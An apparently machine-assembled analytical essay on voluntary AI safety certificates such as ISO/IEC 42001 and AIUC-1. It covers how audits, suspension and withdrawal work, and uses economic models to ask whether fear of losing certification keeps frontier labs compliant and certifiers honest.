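# Losing a voluntary AI safety certificate: what it costs a lab and whether the cost keeps labs compliant

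## What it means to hold and lose an AI safety certificate

An AI safety certificate is a statement by an outside body, the certifier, that a developer, an AI system or a process met a stated standard at a stated time. The certifier checks the developer against the standard, issues the certificate, and can later suspend or withdraw it. In a voluntary regime, a developer may lawfully build and sell AI without a certificate. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, compares such regimes with mandatory licensing, which requires a developer to pass an assessment before releasing a model. The agency thought that a sufficiently rigorous and independent voluntary scheme could help people navigate the AI market and push developers to compete on trustworthiness. It also recorded a worry that licensing would protect large incumbents from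 newcomers.

A voluntary scheme has no fines or bans, so the certifier can only penalize a developer by withdrawing its certificate. The scheme therefore holds a developer to its standard only while the certificate is worth more to that developer than the standard costs to meet. The certificate benefit is what a holder gains per year over an otherwise equal developer without a certificate, for example through extra contracts or cheaper insurance. The compliance cost is what meeting the standard costs per year in staff, audits, tests and delayed releases. For a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models), the delays probably matter most, since a few months' lead over rivals can be worth far more than an audit costs.

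Two existing schemes show how this works. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI. AIUC-1 covers AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with tools and data.

### Who writes the standard and who checks the auditor

A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental organisations in Geneva, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Anda Bologa explains in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that the standard requires a company to name the people responsible for its AI, assess the risks, keep records of its decisions, monitor how its systems perform and act when something goes wrong. These roles, policies and procedures make up an AI management system.

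Private firms, not ISO, audit companies and issue the certificates. A higher body, public or private, accredits those firms, meaning it approves them as certifiers. ANAB, one such body in the United States, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba. Schellman (2026), a competitor of Sensiba, claims to have been the first to receive it. The UK Accreditation Service followed in January 2026 by accrediting the British Standards Institution.

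An accredited certifier must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist India's accreditation board uses to examine applicants, reproduces these rules. A certifier must carry insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. It may not advise clients on AI management or carry out their internal audits. The people who audit a client may not decide on its certificate, though the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

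The effect of losing a certificate depends on whether it covers a management system, a product or a single version of a model. A company that loses a certificate for its management system loses certification for everything in the certificate's scope. A certificate for one model version would become useless once the developer replaced that version, even if nobody withdrew the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 covers only the management system. NABCB requires every certificate to carry a notice that it does not authorise the holder to label products, and the holder may not use the certifier's mark in a way that suggests the certifier has approved a product.

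Several frontier labs hold this certificate. Anthropic announced that it was one of the first to obtain it, and keeps the certificate on its Trust Center, a web page for security documents. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as covered. OpenAI claims on its security page that the certificate covers its consumer and business products and models, according to *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*, a blog post by the security vendor Bright Defense. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, report a certificate for the management system behind IBM's Granite language models. CEPA adds Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and notes that large technology companies have certified parts of their AI operations. Its list doesn't include Meta or xAI, but it may be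 incomplete.

### From first audit to withdrawal

The company applies and proposes a scope. A certifier that declines the application must give the company its reasons. If the certifier accepts, the audit runs in two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's AI policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability, which defines what the certificate covers. In stage 2, they check whether the company follows its policies and procedures. They rely on samples of records, interviews and observation, and must tell the company that sampling leaves some uncertainty. If the company wants to withhold source code or raw data from the auditors, the certifier judges whether it can still audit properly. If it cannot, the audit does not go ahead.

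The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, a partial check that covers complaints, recent changes and whether earlier faults have been fixed. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the decision to certify, and a full recertification audit follows in the third year. Between visits, the company must report anything that may affect its ability to meet the standard. The examples in the rules are organisational, such as new owners, key managers or sites, or major changes to processes. They do not include the release of a more capable model, so a lab would have to judge for itself whether a release counts. Certifiers may also audit at short notice to investigate a complaint.

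When auditors find that the company has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity and the evidence for it. The company must analyse the cause and correct the fault by a deadline the certifier sets. A nonconformity is major if it is serious enough to put the system's results in doubt. Before granting or renewing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformities, but it need only accept the company's plan for correcting minor ones.

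The ISO rules leave the number of days to the certifier. PJR, which certifies management systems, uses a timetable that is not specific to AI. PJR sends a warning that gives the client 30 days to submit acceptable corrections, suspends the certificate about 105 days after the audit, and moves to withdrawal at about 135 days.

Under the clauses that NABCB reproduces, a certifier must suspend a certificate if the management system persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, if the company does not allow audits at the required intervals, or if the company asks for a suspension. Certifiers add their own grounds. TUV USA's *Suspension, Withdrawal and Changes on Certification* (2024) includes misuse of the certificate or logo, and its older *Certification Reduction of Scope Suspension or Withdrawal* (2016) included unpaid bills. A suspended certificate is invalid until the company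 resolves the problem and the certifier restores it. If the company does not resolve the problem in the time allowed, usually six months at most, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope to the parts that comply. The company can appeal, and the certifier must assign the appeal to people who neither did the audit nor made the decision.

Suppose a lab stops applying a required control the day after it receives its certificate, and reports nothing. The first scheduled audit may be 12 months away, and on PJR's timetable a suspension would follow about 105 days later. Unless a complaint brought the auditors in earlier, the lab would have held a valid certificate for more than 15 months while in breach of the standard, and a frontier lab can release several models in that time. A certifier could act faster on a serious failure, but the ISO clause on suspension sets no deadline.

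A certificate lapses if it expires before the certifier completes recertification. The certifier can restore it within six months if the company finishes the outstanding work; after that, the company must repeat at least stage 2. The clauses on withdrawal set no waiting period before a company can apply again. A company can also transfer a current certificate to another certifier, which must obtain enough information to make its own decision.

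Outsiders learn little of this. A certifier must disclose a certificate's status to anyone who asks but need not publish it. In exceptional cases, for instance on security grounds, a client can have even this information restricted. The audit findings stay confidential unless the client agrees to release them or the law requires it. After a withdrawal, the company has to stop advertising the certificate, so a customer who never asks might notice only that a logo has gone from its website. The aerospace industry is stricter. Under the 2016 procedure, TUV USA entered every change in an aerospace client's status in an industry database, OASIS, within 14 days. The rules for AI management systems do not require certifiers to report changes in this way.

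### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

AIUC-1 runs on a faster cycle. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025 for companies that sell AI agents. Its 51 requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* describes the procedure from the perspective of ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate. It begins with a gap assessment, which compares the company's existing safeguards with the requirements, and the company then fixes any gaps. Next, AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks to try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests. Finally, an audit firm examines the evidence. The process typically takes four to eight weeks.

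The certificate is valid for 12 months, with technical tests every quarter and a full audit every year. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry by another certificate holder, the certificate remains valid only with a test at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives the same interval for outside tests of harmful and out-of-scope outputs. For the lab in the earlier example, quarterly testing would cut the wait for the next scheduled check from a year to three months, if the missing control affected something the tests measure.

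AIUC fills most of the roles that ISO/IEC 42001 divides among separate bodies. It wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the audit firms and sells the insurance that certification makes available. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares the conflicts of interest in this combination to those of credit rating agencies. The audit firms collect evidence and write the reports. To earn full accreditation, a firm must carry out an audit under AIUC's scrutiny, as Sensiba (2026) did at Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. No outside body accredits AIUC the way ANAB accredits Schellman for ISO/IEC 42001.

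Many software suppliers already give their business customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls over its service and the data it handles. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs these reports, which do not cover risks specific to AI agents. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, according to Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), whose firm sells both. Some suppliers, such as Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, already had an AIUC-1 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. The pairing might make the loss of an AIUC-1 certificate easier to notice, since a buyer who asks for a SOC 2 report every year could ask for the AIUC-1 result at the same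 time.

The consequences of a failed test are unclear. Zeltser and Schellman both describe the quarterly tests, but neither describes how the certificate of an agent that fails one would be suspended or withdrawn, or mentions a public list of withdrawals. Fin's condition implies that a company loses its certificate if it skips a test. It doesn't cover a company that takes the test and does badly, whose customers would want to know how long AIUC gives it to improve. The nearest thing to a public record is the STAR Registry, a public list of cloud and AI providers and their security controls. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), the non-profit that runs it, announced in June 2026 that listed providers could add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries. The announcement contains no plan for showing that a provider has lost the mark.

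### Why neither certificate shows that a frontier model is safe

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines a company's processes. Google Cloud notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", and in stage 2 the auditors check whether the company follows its own policies. The certifier must also confirm that the company's risk assessment reflects its actual activities. But none of these requirements sets a level of danger above which a lab may not release a model, so a lab with a lenient release policy could pass by following it carefully. CEPA points out that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

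AIUC-1 does involve tests of behaviour, but they test an agent inside a product. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. Suppose a shop has a certificate for a customer-service agent that runs on a frontier model. The tests would show how well that agent resists attempts to extract customers' addresses, but very little about what the same model, with different tools and fewer restrictions, could do for someone planning a cyberattack. The standard's society group of requirements addresses cyber and catastrophic misuse, but Zeltser warns that a company can satisfy controls in this group with documentation alone.

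This limits what anyone can learn from a withdrawal. A lab could lose its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for skipping internal audits, even though its models were as safe as before. It could also keep the certificate and release a dangerous model. A customer who understands this has less reason to leave when a lab loses its certificate, which lowers the certificate benefit. Customers may still want the certificate as evidence that an outsider has looked at how the lab manages AI.

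### Losing a certificate, leaving a scheme and never joining

Three hypothetical labs are missing from a list of certificate holders. Lab A never applied. Lab B held a certificate for three years and let it lapse. Lab C held one until the certifier withdrew it for cause.

An outsider can learn little from Lab A's absence, because the lab may have expected to fail or thought that no customer cared. The withdrawal of Lab C's certificate is a much worse sign, since an outside body examined the company, found a serious fault and did not see it fixed. Lab B can say that it left for commercial reasons, and nobody outside can check because the audit findings are confidential.

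Lab C therefore has a strong motive to put itself in Lab B's position before the certifier acts, and the rules make this fairly easy. A company may let its certificate expire or request its own suspension, and TUV USA's 2016 procedure required no investigation or corrective action when a client requested suspension because of business conditions. If labs use these exits, withdrawals for cause will be rare even in a scheme where many holders fall short, and a lab's decision will often depend on what it would lose by leaving quietly, which is probably less than it would lose from a public withdrawal.

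Neither CEPA's survey of holders nor Zeltser's review of AIUC-1 mentions a frontier lab that has lost a safety certificate, and no such case seems to have become public. This is only weak evidence that labs comply, because a short suspension could happen without becoming public and the certificates are new. Those issued under ANAB's accreditation since September 2024 should not expire before September 2027, so none has yet reached its first expiry date. The evidence on what losing a certificate would cost a frontier lab is therefore indirect, and has to come from economic models, experiments, other industries, the texts of laws and contracts, and the record of labs that broke or dropped commitments with no certificate attached.

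### Who could make a loss costly

If a lab loses its certificate, customers could stop buying from it or refuse to renew contracts until it is certified again. Insurers could raise the premium or end cover that depends on certification, as AIUC's does. Investors could value the company lower if they expected it to lose sales. In a lawsuit after an accident, a court could treat the withdrawal as evidence that the lab knew about a fault. Staff who joined because of the lab's safety promises could leave, which would hurt a company that depends on a small number of researchers. Rival labs could advertise their own certificates to its customers. Governments could write certificates into procurement rules or pass mandatory laws after repeated losses. California's SB 813 and a Connecticut pilot both concern state-approved private assessors, while the White House accord of September 2026 calls for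 outside assessment without defining who may carry it out. None of these parties can respond until they hear about the loss, and a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 only has to tell those who ask. Customers and insurers could require the lab by contract to report any change in its status.

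## Models of the lab's choice: when the fear of loss outweighs the gain from cutting corners

Economists have long asked why a firm would keep a promise that no court will enforce. The usual answer is that a firm that cheats loses future business. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) calculates how much future business a firm must stand to lose before it stays honest. The same reasoning applies fairly directly to voluntary certificates, because a certifier, like the firm's customers, can punish cheating only by ending the relationship.

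### The premium that keeps a seller honest

In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm promises high quality, and buyers cannot check the quality before they buy. The firm can keep its promise, or it can make the cheapest version and sell it at the full price. If it cheats even one buyer, every buyer knows by the next period and none trusts it again.

Even this harsh penalty fails in a perfectly competitive market. Competition pushes the price down to cost, so an honest firm earns only the normal return it could earn elsewhere. Because it loses nothing when its customers leave, it cheats. Buyers foresee this and pay only for minimum quality, so nobody makes the better product, even though some buyers would have paid what it costs to make.

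A price above cost gives a firm a reason to stay honest, because the firm then earns a premium every period and would lose it by cheating. Klein and Leffler call this premium "protection money" that buyers pay to the firm. They show that a firm stays honest as long as one period of cheating brings in less than (1 + r)/r times its honest profit per period, where r is the interest rate. At an interest rate of 5%, cheating is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 21 times the honest profit per period.

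A premium attracts new firms, which compete it away by spending on things that lose their value if the firm cheats, such as a logo, an expensive shopfront or an advertising campaign. This spending works like collateral. A frontier lab has invested far more money than any shop, but most of that investment would keep its value if the lab lost its safety certificate. The lab would still have its data centres and trained models, and could go on selling to customers who never asked about the certificate.

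Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a formula for the premium. The price of a good product must equal its cost plus r times the saving from cutting quality to the minimum. If a good unit costs 100 to make, the worst unit the law allows costs 60, and r is 10%, the price must be at least 104.

The premium grows when buyers have trouble noticing bad quality. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something that is hard to judge even after purchase. If a cut in quality has only a one-in-five chance of being discovered each period, the formula multiplies the premium by five, and the price in the example rises to 120.

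Buyers of AI are badly placed to notice when a lab cuts corners. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares them to airline passengers, who cannot evaluate aviation software, and points out that waiting for accidents is a dangerous way to learn. A certifier inspects the lab on the buyers' behalf. The expected loss from a breach then depends on how likely the certifier is to find it and act on it, and on how many buyers hear about it afterwards.

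### Certificates as club membership

Unlike a brand, a certificate is shared by many firms. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* therefore treats voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. Members' main expense is following the club's rules, which costs far more than any fee. In return they share the club's good name, which the club can keep outsiders from using. Everyone benefits from the resulting cleaner air, including non-members.

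Potoski and Prakash separate the reward for joining the club from the reward for good behaviour. A factory that cuts pollution may save on fuel, but it could do that without joining, so only the extra benefit of membership gives it a reason to join. The benefit of an AI safety certificate has to be measured the same way. A lab that tests its models carefully may sell more because the models work better, and it would keep those sales if it lost the certificate.

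van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, turned the idea into a formal model. Their club inspects members and expels cheats for ever. In the simplest version, it catches a cheat with a fixed probability at the start of each period. A member stays honest only if membership leaves it with a large enough profit after it has paid for compliance and its share of the club's costs. The profit it needs rises with the cost of compliance and falls with the chance of getting caught.

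The model also shows why buyers need to see expulsions. Suppose any firm may join and inspections are imperfect. Each new member eventually adds to the cost of running the club, which reduces everyone's profit. If buyers cannot see expulsions, firms keep joining until members have too little left to lose, and then they cheat. Buyers who understand this won't pay extra for the club's label. If buyers can see expulsions, firms stop joining before that point because they know that many expulsions would drive buyers away.

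ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to the first case, since its certifiers need not publish withdrawals. Frontier labs are somewhat protected from overcrowding, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. But any company that uses AI can seek the certificate, so the label could still become too common to be worth much.

### A condition for compliance

The condition below is an illustration in the tradition of these models. None of the sources states it in this form, and the numbers are invented to show how it behaves. It uses seven quantities:

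- b is the yearly certificate benefit.
- c is the yearly compliance cost.
- p is the chance, each year, that a breach leads to withdrawal.
- d is the weight the lab puts on next year's money against this year's. At d = 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.
- T is the number of years the lab goes without the certificate after a withdrawal.
- L is a one-off loss at withdrawal, such as a forfeited deposit.
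- G is a one-off gain from the breach beyond the yearly saving, such as an unusually valuable early release.

The benefit b could include sales and recruitment. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) write that a reputation for safe development would probably help AI companies attract the best talent and the most customers.

Suppose a certified lab considers breaching the standard for one year. Doing so would save it c and gain it G, an immediate benefit of c + G.

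The certifier withdraws the certificate at the end of the year with probability p. The lab then loses b in each of the next T years but saves c, since it no longer has to meet the standard, so its net loss is b − c per year. Discounted to today, the first year's loss is d(b − c), the second is d²(b − c), and so on, for a total of (b − c) · d(1 − d^T)/(1 − d). The lab also loses L next year, which is equivalent to losing d·L today.

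A breach therefore has an expected cost of p times all these losses. The lab complies if the gain is no larger than that:

c + G ≤ d·p·[(1 − d^T)(b − c)/(1 − d) + L]

Checking a one-year breach is enough, because if a lab would not gain from cheating for one year, it would not gain from cheating for several. This is a standard result for repeated games, which van 't Veld and Kotchen also use.

The condition is easiest to read when there is no one-off gain or loss, so that G and L are both zero. Rearranging it gives the smallest benefit that keeps the lab compliant:

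b ≥ c·[1 + (1 − d)/(d·p·(1 − d^T))]

| Case | d | p | Years without certificate | Smallest b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss | 0.9 | 0.2 | for ever | 1.56c |
| Three-year loss | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3 | 3.05c |
| One-year loss | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 6.56c |
| Permanent loss, weak detection | 0.9 | 0.05 | for ever | 3.22c |
| Permanent loss, short horizon | 0.5 | 0.2 | for ever | 6c |

When the loss is permanent, the formula simplifies to c·(1 + r/p), where r is the interest rate that corresponds to d. This has the same form as Shapiro's premium with imperfect detection, and it matches van 't Veld and Kotchen's model if their club inspects at the end of each period. If the club inspects at the start instead, a cheat that is caught loses its membership before it can sell anything, and the threshold in the first row falls from 1.56c to 1.4c.

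**Quick reinstatement** weakens the deterrent more than anything else in the table. At d = 0.9, losing b − c for ever is equivalent to losing nine years of it at once, but a one-year loss is equivalent to only 0.9 of a year. The deterrent is ten times weaker, so the net benefit b − c has to be ten times larger to compensate, 5.56c instead of 0.56c. The ISO clauses allow a return at least this quick. If the worst penalty were six months without the certificate, the usual limit on a suspension, b would have to be about 12 times c.

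**Weak detection** matters because a lab weighs the loss of its certificate by p, the probability that a breach leads to withdrawal. If auditors notice four breaches in five, rate half of those as major, and half of the major findings end in withdrawal, then p is only 0.2. Whether a major finding ends in withdrawal depends partly on whether the certifier is willing to lose a paying client. It also depends on the lab, which could bring p close to zero by cutting corners only until the auditors object and then fixing the problem before their deadline.

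More frequent checks lower the threshold considerably. Klein and Leffler observe that the interest rate in their model covers the time between purchases, so quality costs less to assure when buyers come back often. The same applies to audits. If a certifier checked every quarter, as AIUC does for agents, and each check were as likely to end in withdrawal as the annual audit in the first row, the threshold would fall from 1.56c to about 1.13c, because the lab would save only three months of compliance cost before the next check.

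Impatience has a large effect too. At d = 0.5, the lab values all its future losses at just one year of b − c today. If weak detection, a one-year loss and a short horizon combine, b has to be 41 times c, and it is hard to imagine a certificate worth that much.

These figures all assume that a lab loses the whole benefit when its certificate is withdrawn. Klein and Leffler make a similar assumption about buyers, and add in a footnote that the premium has to be higher if word spreads poorly. If half of the benefit comes from customers who never hear about the withdrawal, the lab keeps that half and no longer pays c, so the threshold for a permanent loss doubles, from 1.56c to 3.11c. A public register of withdrawals could therefore deter corner-cutting as much as a large increase in what buyers pay for the certificate.

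A one-off gain from a breach further raises the b needed to keep the lab compliant. Let c be 10 and suppose a breach lets the lab release a model early, for an extra gain of 50. With d = 0.9, p = 0.2 and a permanent loss, b must be at least 43, compared with 15.6 without the early release. The certifier could rely on a one-off penalty instead, but the lab would face it only one time in five, and a year later, so offsetting each extra dollar of gain would take about $5.60 of penalty.

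### Wanting the certificate and keeping the standard

A certificate worth more than it costs (b > c) gives a lab a reason to join, but it may not keep the lab compliant. If c = 10, b = 13, d = 0.9, p = 0.2 and the loss is permanent, an honest lab gains 3 a year from the certificate, so it applies. Once the lab is certified, breaching for a year saves it 10 but has an expected loss of 5.4, so it does best by passing the first audit and then cutting corners.

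The same is true for any b between 10 and 15.6. In this range a lab wants the certificate but would rather not meet its requirements. Even a lab with b below 10 could benefit from applying if it could pass the first audit cheaply and stop complying soon afterwards.

In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski separate a firm's decision to join a club from its decision to follow the club's rules. The firm decides whether to join by comparing benefits with costs, while its decision to follow the rules is likely to depend on monitoring and enforcement. In their article on green clubs, they worried about whether firms would follow the rules of ISO 14001, an environmental standard that, like ISO/IEC 42001, is built on management systems and audits. Joining requires no investment that would be wasted if the firm left, and the programme did not seem to have a way to punish members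 who broke its rules.

A long list of certified labs is weak evidence that the scheme is working. It shows that labs think the certificate is worth having, which would be true whether or not they complied.

### Five labs and one departure

So far b has been fixed, but a certificate's value to one lab probably depends on how many rivals hold it. A government department can hardly require a certificate in its tenders if only one supplier holds it. Buyers are also more likely to have heard of a scheme that covers most of the market, as van 't Veld and Kotchen point out.

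Suppose there are five frontier labs. Compliance costs each of them 10 a year, and the certificate is worth 4 a year to its holder for every other lab that holds one. With d = 0.9, p = 0.2 and a permanent loss, a lab stays compliant only if b is at least 15.6.

When all five labs are certified, each has four certified rivals, so b is 16 and all five comply, but by a small margin. Now suppose one lab leaves, perhaps because its new owners dislike audits. For the other four, b falls to 12. They still want to keep their certificates, because compliance costs only 10. But a breach now saves a lab 10 and carries an expected loss of only 3.6, so all four do better by breaching.

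At first, the only visible change is that the list of holders has shrunk from five labs to four. The four may advertise their certificates as much as before. If all four are in breach, there is a 59% chance that at least one loses its certificate within the year. If one does, b falls to 8 for the remaining three, which is too little to justify the 10 an honest lab spends on complying. The three might keep their certificates anyway, because a lab in breach gets the 8 without spending the 10.

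Requiring each lab to post a deposit that it forfeits on withdrawal could stop this. A deposit of about 36, more than three and a half years of compliance costs, would make compliance worthwhile again for the four labs that remain. Labs would also have to forfeit it if they left while under investigation. Otherwise, they could let the certificate lapse as soon as an audit went badly.

In the example, each extra holder makes the certificate more valuable, but this assumption may be wrong. Potoski and Prakash argue that a club that everyone joins does little to distinguish its members. Van 't Veld and Kotchen likewise expect the net benefit per member to rise at first and then fall as the club grows. If five frontier labs are already too many, one departure could make the certificate more valuable to the rest and strengthen their reasons to comply.

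I would not expect this to happen with so few labs, because a lab that loses its certificate must compete with rivals that still have theirs. If only one of five labs is uncertified, it stands out, and a buyer who wants a certified supplier has four others to choose from. A lab could therefore lose many customers by losing its certificate, even if being certified wins it few when every lab is certified.

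### What a race does to the deterrent

The weight d reflects both ordinary impatience and how likely the lab thinks it is that the certificate will soon stop mattering, for instance because one company will have pulled too far ahead for customers to have a real choice. If impatience alone would give a lab a d of 0.9, but it sees a 44% chance each year that the certificate will stop mattering, it should act as if d were 0.5. The benefit it needs in order to comply then rises from 1.56c to 6c.

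A known end date is worse, as Klein and Leffler explain in a footnote. In its last period a firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats however large the premium is. Buyers know this and stop paying the premium in that period, which leaves the firm with nothing to lose in the period before, and so on back to the start. If nobody knows which period will be the last, the premium can still deter cheating, although some buyers will have the bad luck to deal with a firm that is about to close.

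Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that if progress is very rapid, responsible development may become more like a game companies play once than one they play repeatedly, which gives them less reason to cooperate. They consider a race with a definite finishing line speculative, and think AI companies might instead race forever to stay ahead of each other. In an endless race, d could stay high, but each lab would still face pressure to move fast.

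That pressure raises both c and G. When one lab cuts its spending on safety to speed up, it improves its own expected position and worsens everyone else's. A delay that did its rivals little harm last year now loses them customers, so their c rises, and an early release becomes more tempting, which raises their G. Askell and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom. They note that it depends on a real advantage to being first, which does not always exist, and that a lab with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. The same scheme may therefore keep some labs compliant and not others. If b is twice c, a comfortable leader with a d of 0.9 complies and a close challenger with a d of 0.5 does not.

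Expected growth has the opposite effect. A firm that expects its sales to grow has more to lose, and Klein and Leffler find that it needs a smaller premium to stay honest. If the challenger expects its net benefit from the certificate to grow by 50% a year for as long as the race lasts, its threshold drops from 6c to about 2.7c. Sales growth lowers the threshold only if the certificate's value grows too. If the new customers choose a model for its abilities and never ask about certificates, b stays the same even as the lab grows.

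### Mistakes, and penalties too large to accept

The condition also assumes that a compliant lab never loses its certificate, but auditors work from samples and sometimes make mistakes. Mistaken withdrawals weaken the deterrent because they make membership less valuable to honest labs and narrow the gap in risk between honest labs and cheats. If 2% of compliant labs lost their certificates by mistake each year, the threshold for a permanent loss would rise from 1.56c to 1.73c, and at 5% it would rise to 2.07c.

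Mistaken penalties matter much more when they are large and one-off. In theory, a scheme can always deter breaches by raising L enough, but a lab that might forfeit its deposit through no fault of its own will weigh that risk before joining. Coglianese and Nash's *Government Clubs* describes a tension in all clubs between attracting members and upholding standards, which can be quantified here.

For the four remaining labs in the earlier example, b = 12 and c = 10. If 2% of compliant labs lose their certificates by mistake each year, a deposit must be at least 53 to deter breaches, and an honest lab will accept up to 111, so any deposit in that range works. If the error rate is 5%, the deposit must be at least 87, but an honest lab will accept no more than 44, so no deposit works. The scheme would then need better audits or a more valuable certificate, and a harsher penalty would only drive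 labs out of it.

### Harm that no customer pays for

The condition does not include the public's losses from an unsafe model. This is not always a problem, because a penalty only has to exceed the lab's gain from the breach, which can be far less than the harm. Suppose a breach creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would cost the public $1 trillion, an expected harm of $1 billion. If the breach would earn the lab $100 million and the expected cost of losing the certificate is $150 million, the lab complies.

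If the breach would instead earn the lab $200 million, it goes ahead, even though the expected harm is five times its gain. Fear of its own losses in the accident might deter it, but a lab cannot lose more than it is worth. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may therefore give too little weight to the most extreme risks. Withdrawing the certificate after the accident would be too late in any case.

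The standard may also be too low. In van 't Veld and Kotchen's model, an industry-run club sets the standard most profitable for its members, which depends on what buyers will pay for. The club ignores benefits to everyone else, so its standard is too lax whenever outsiders benefit too. Buyers of AI models might pay for protection against leaked data, but few would pay much extra to reduce the risk that a stranger uses the same model to attack a power grid. Labs could comply fully with such a standard without reducing the largest risks.

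Klein and Leffler do not think markets can enforce every promise. Where the necessary premium is high and contracts are expensive to write and enforce, they suggest government standards may be cheaper. They also expect market enforcement to fail when a cheating firm can expand its sales enormously at little extra cost. Their example is money, which costs almost nothing to print. An AI model is somewhat similar, since a lab can sell a finished model to many more customers without retraining it, although it must still pay for the computing power to run it.

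Government standards and certificates can also work together. In Shapiro's model, a higher legal minimum reduces what a firm can save by cheating, and therefore the premium needed to keep it honest. Suppose compliance costs a lab 10, and the law required every lab, certified or not, to take measures that account for 6 of that. If the law were well enforced, breaching the certificate's remaining requirements would save a lab only 4, so the certificate would have to be worth about 6.2 a year to keep the lab compliant, instead of 15.6.

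## Models of the certifier's choice: whether anyone would withdraw the certificate

The deterrent described in the last section depends on p, the chance that a breach leads to withdrawal. If the certifier would rather keep a paying client than withdraw its certificate, p is close to zero however good the auditors are, and no certificate is valuable enough to keep a lab compliant.

### What a certifier loses by dropping a client

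Suppose a certifier has n clients that all pay the same fee, and one of them is in serious breach. If the certifier withdraws the certificate, it keeps the other n − 1 clients. If it does nothing, there is a probability s that a scandal exposes the breach and destroys the whole business, so it keeps (1 − s)n clients on average. Withdrawal is better only if n − 1 > (1 − s)n, which simplifies to s > 1/n.

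A certifier whose only clients are five frontier labs therefore withdraws a bad certificate only if it thinks the chance of scandal is above 20%. With a thousand small clients, the threshold is 0.1%. When fees differ, the threshold is the client's share of the certifier's income. If one lab paid 50 times as much as each of the other 999 clients, the certifier would tolerate a risk of nearly 5% to keep that lab as a client.

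These thresholds are high for frontier AI, where the worst accidents are unlikely in any one year. The example in the last section was a breach with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar accident. A certifier would leave that certificate in place whether it had five clients or 500.

The example leaves out several things that matter:

- **Several certifiers.** If each of the five labs had its own specialist certifier, n would be 1 and no certifier would ever withdraw.
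- **Public funding.** If half of the certifier's income from each lab came from a public fund that kept paying after a withdrawal, the threshold for five labs would fall from 20% to 10%. If all of it did, the certifier would lose nothing by withdrawing.
- **Liability.** If a scandal also cost the certifier damages worth 15 clients' business, the threshold for five labs would fall to 5%.
- **Survival.** If a scandal destroyed only half of the business, the threshold would double to 40%.

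Scandals have hurt some auditors much more than others. Scholl recalls in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that customers abandoned Arthur Andersen after the accounts it had audited for the energy company Enron turned out to be false. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

### When a good name is worth more than a bribe

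*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models this trade-off more fully. In the model, a new seller arrives in each period with one product, whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Buyers would pay exactly what the quality is worth, but they learn the quality only by using the product. An honest certifier inspects the product for a fee and announces its quality. A captured certifier skips the inspection and takes a bribe to announce top quality. Buyers discover the deception when they use the product, and they never trust that certifier again.

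If inspections cost nothing, an honest certifier earns most by charging 0.25. The better half of sellers then apply, so it earns 0.125 per period on average. An uncertified product sells for 0.25 and a product with a top certificate sells for 1, so a bad seller would pay a bribe of up to 0.75, or six periods of the certifier's honest income. The certifier refuses only if its future income is worth at least 0.75 to it today, which requires a discount factor (d in the last section) of about 0.86 or more.

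The temptation is smaller if the bribe is indirect, as it allegedly was at Arthur Andersen, which received lucrative side contracts from Enron. If such favours are worth only half as much to the certifier as they cost the giver, a d of 0.75 is enough.

Certifiers find it harder to stay honest when they share the market. With two certifiers and the same fee, each can expect half the future income, so the same bribe is worth 12 periods of a certifier's income and d has to be at least 0.92. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, because a certifier that serves the whole market can stay honest at a lower fee than certifiers that share it. Price competition therefore tends to leave only one.

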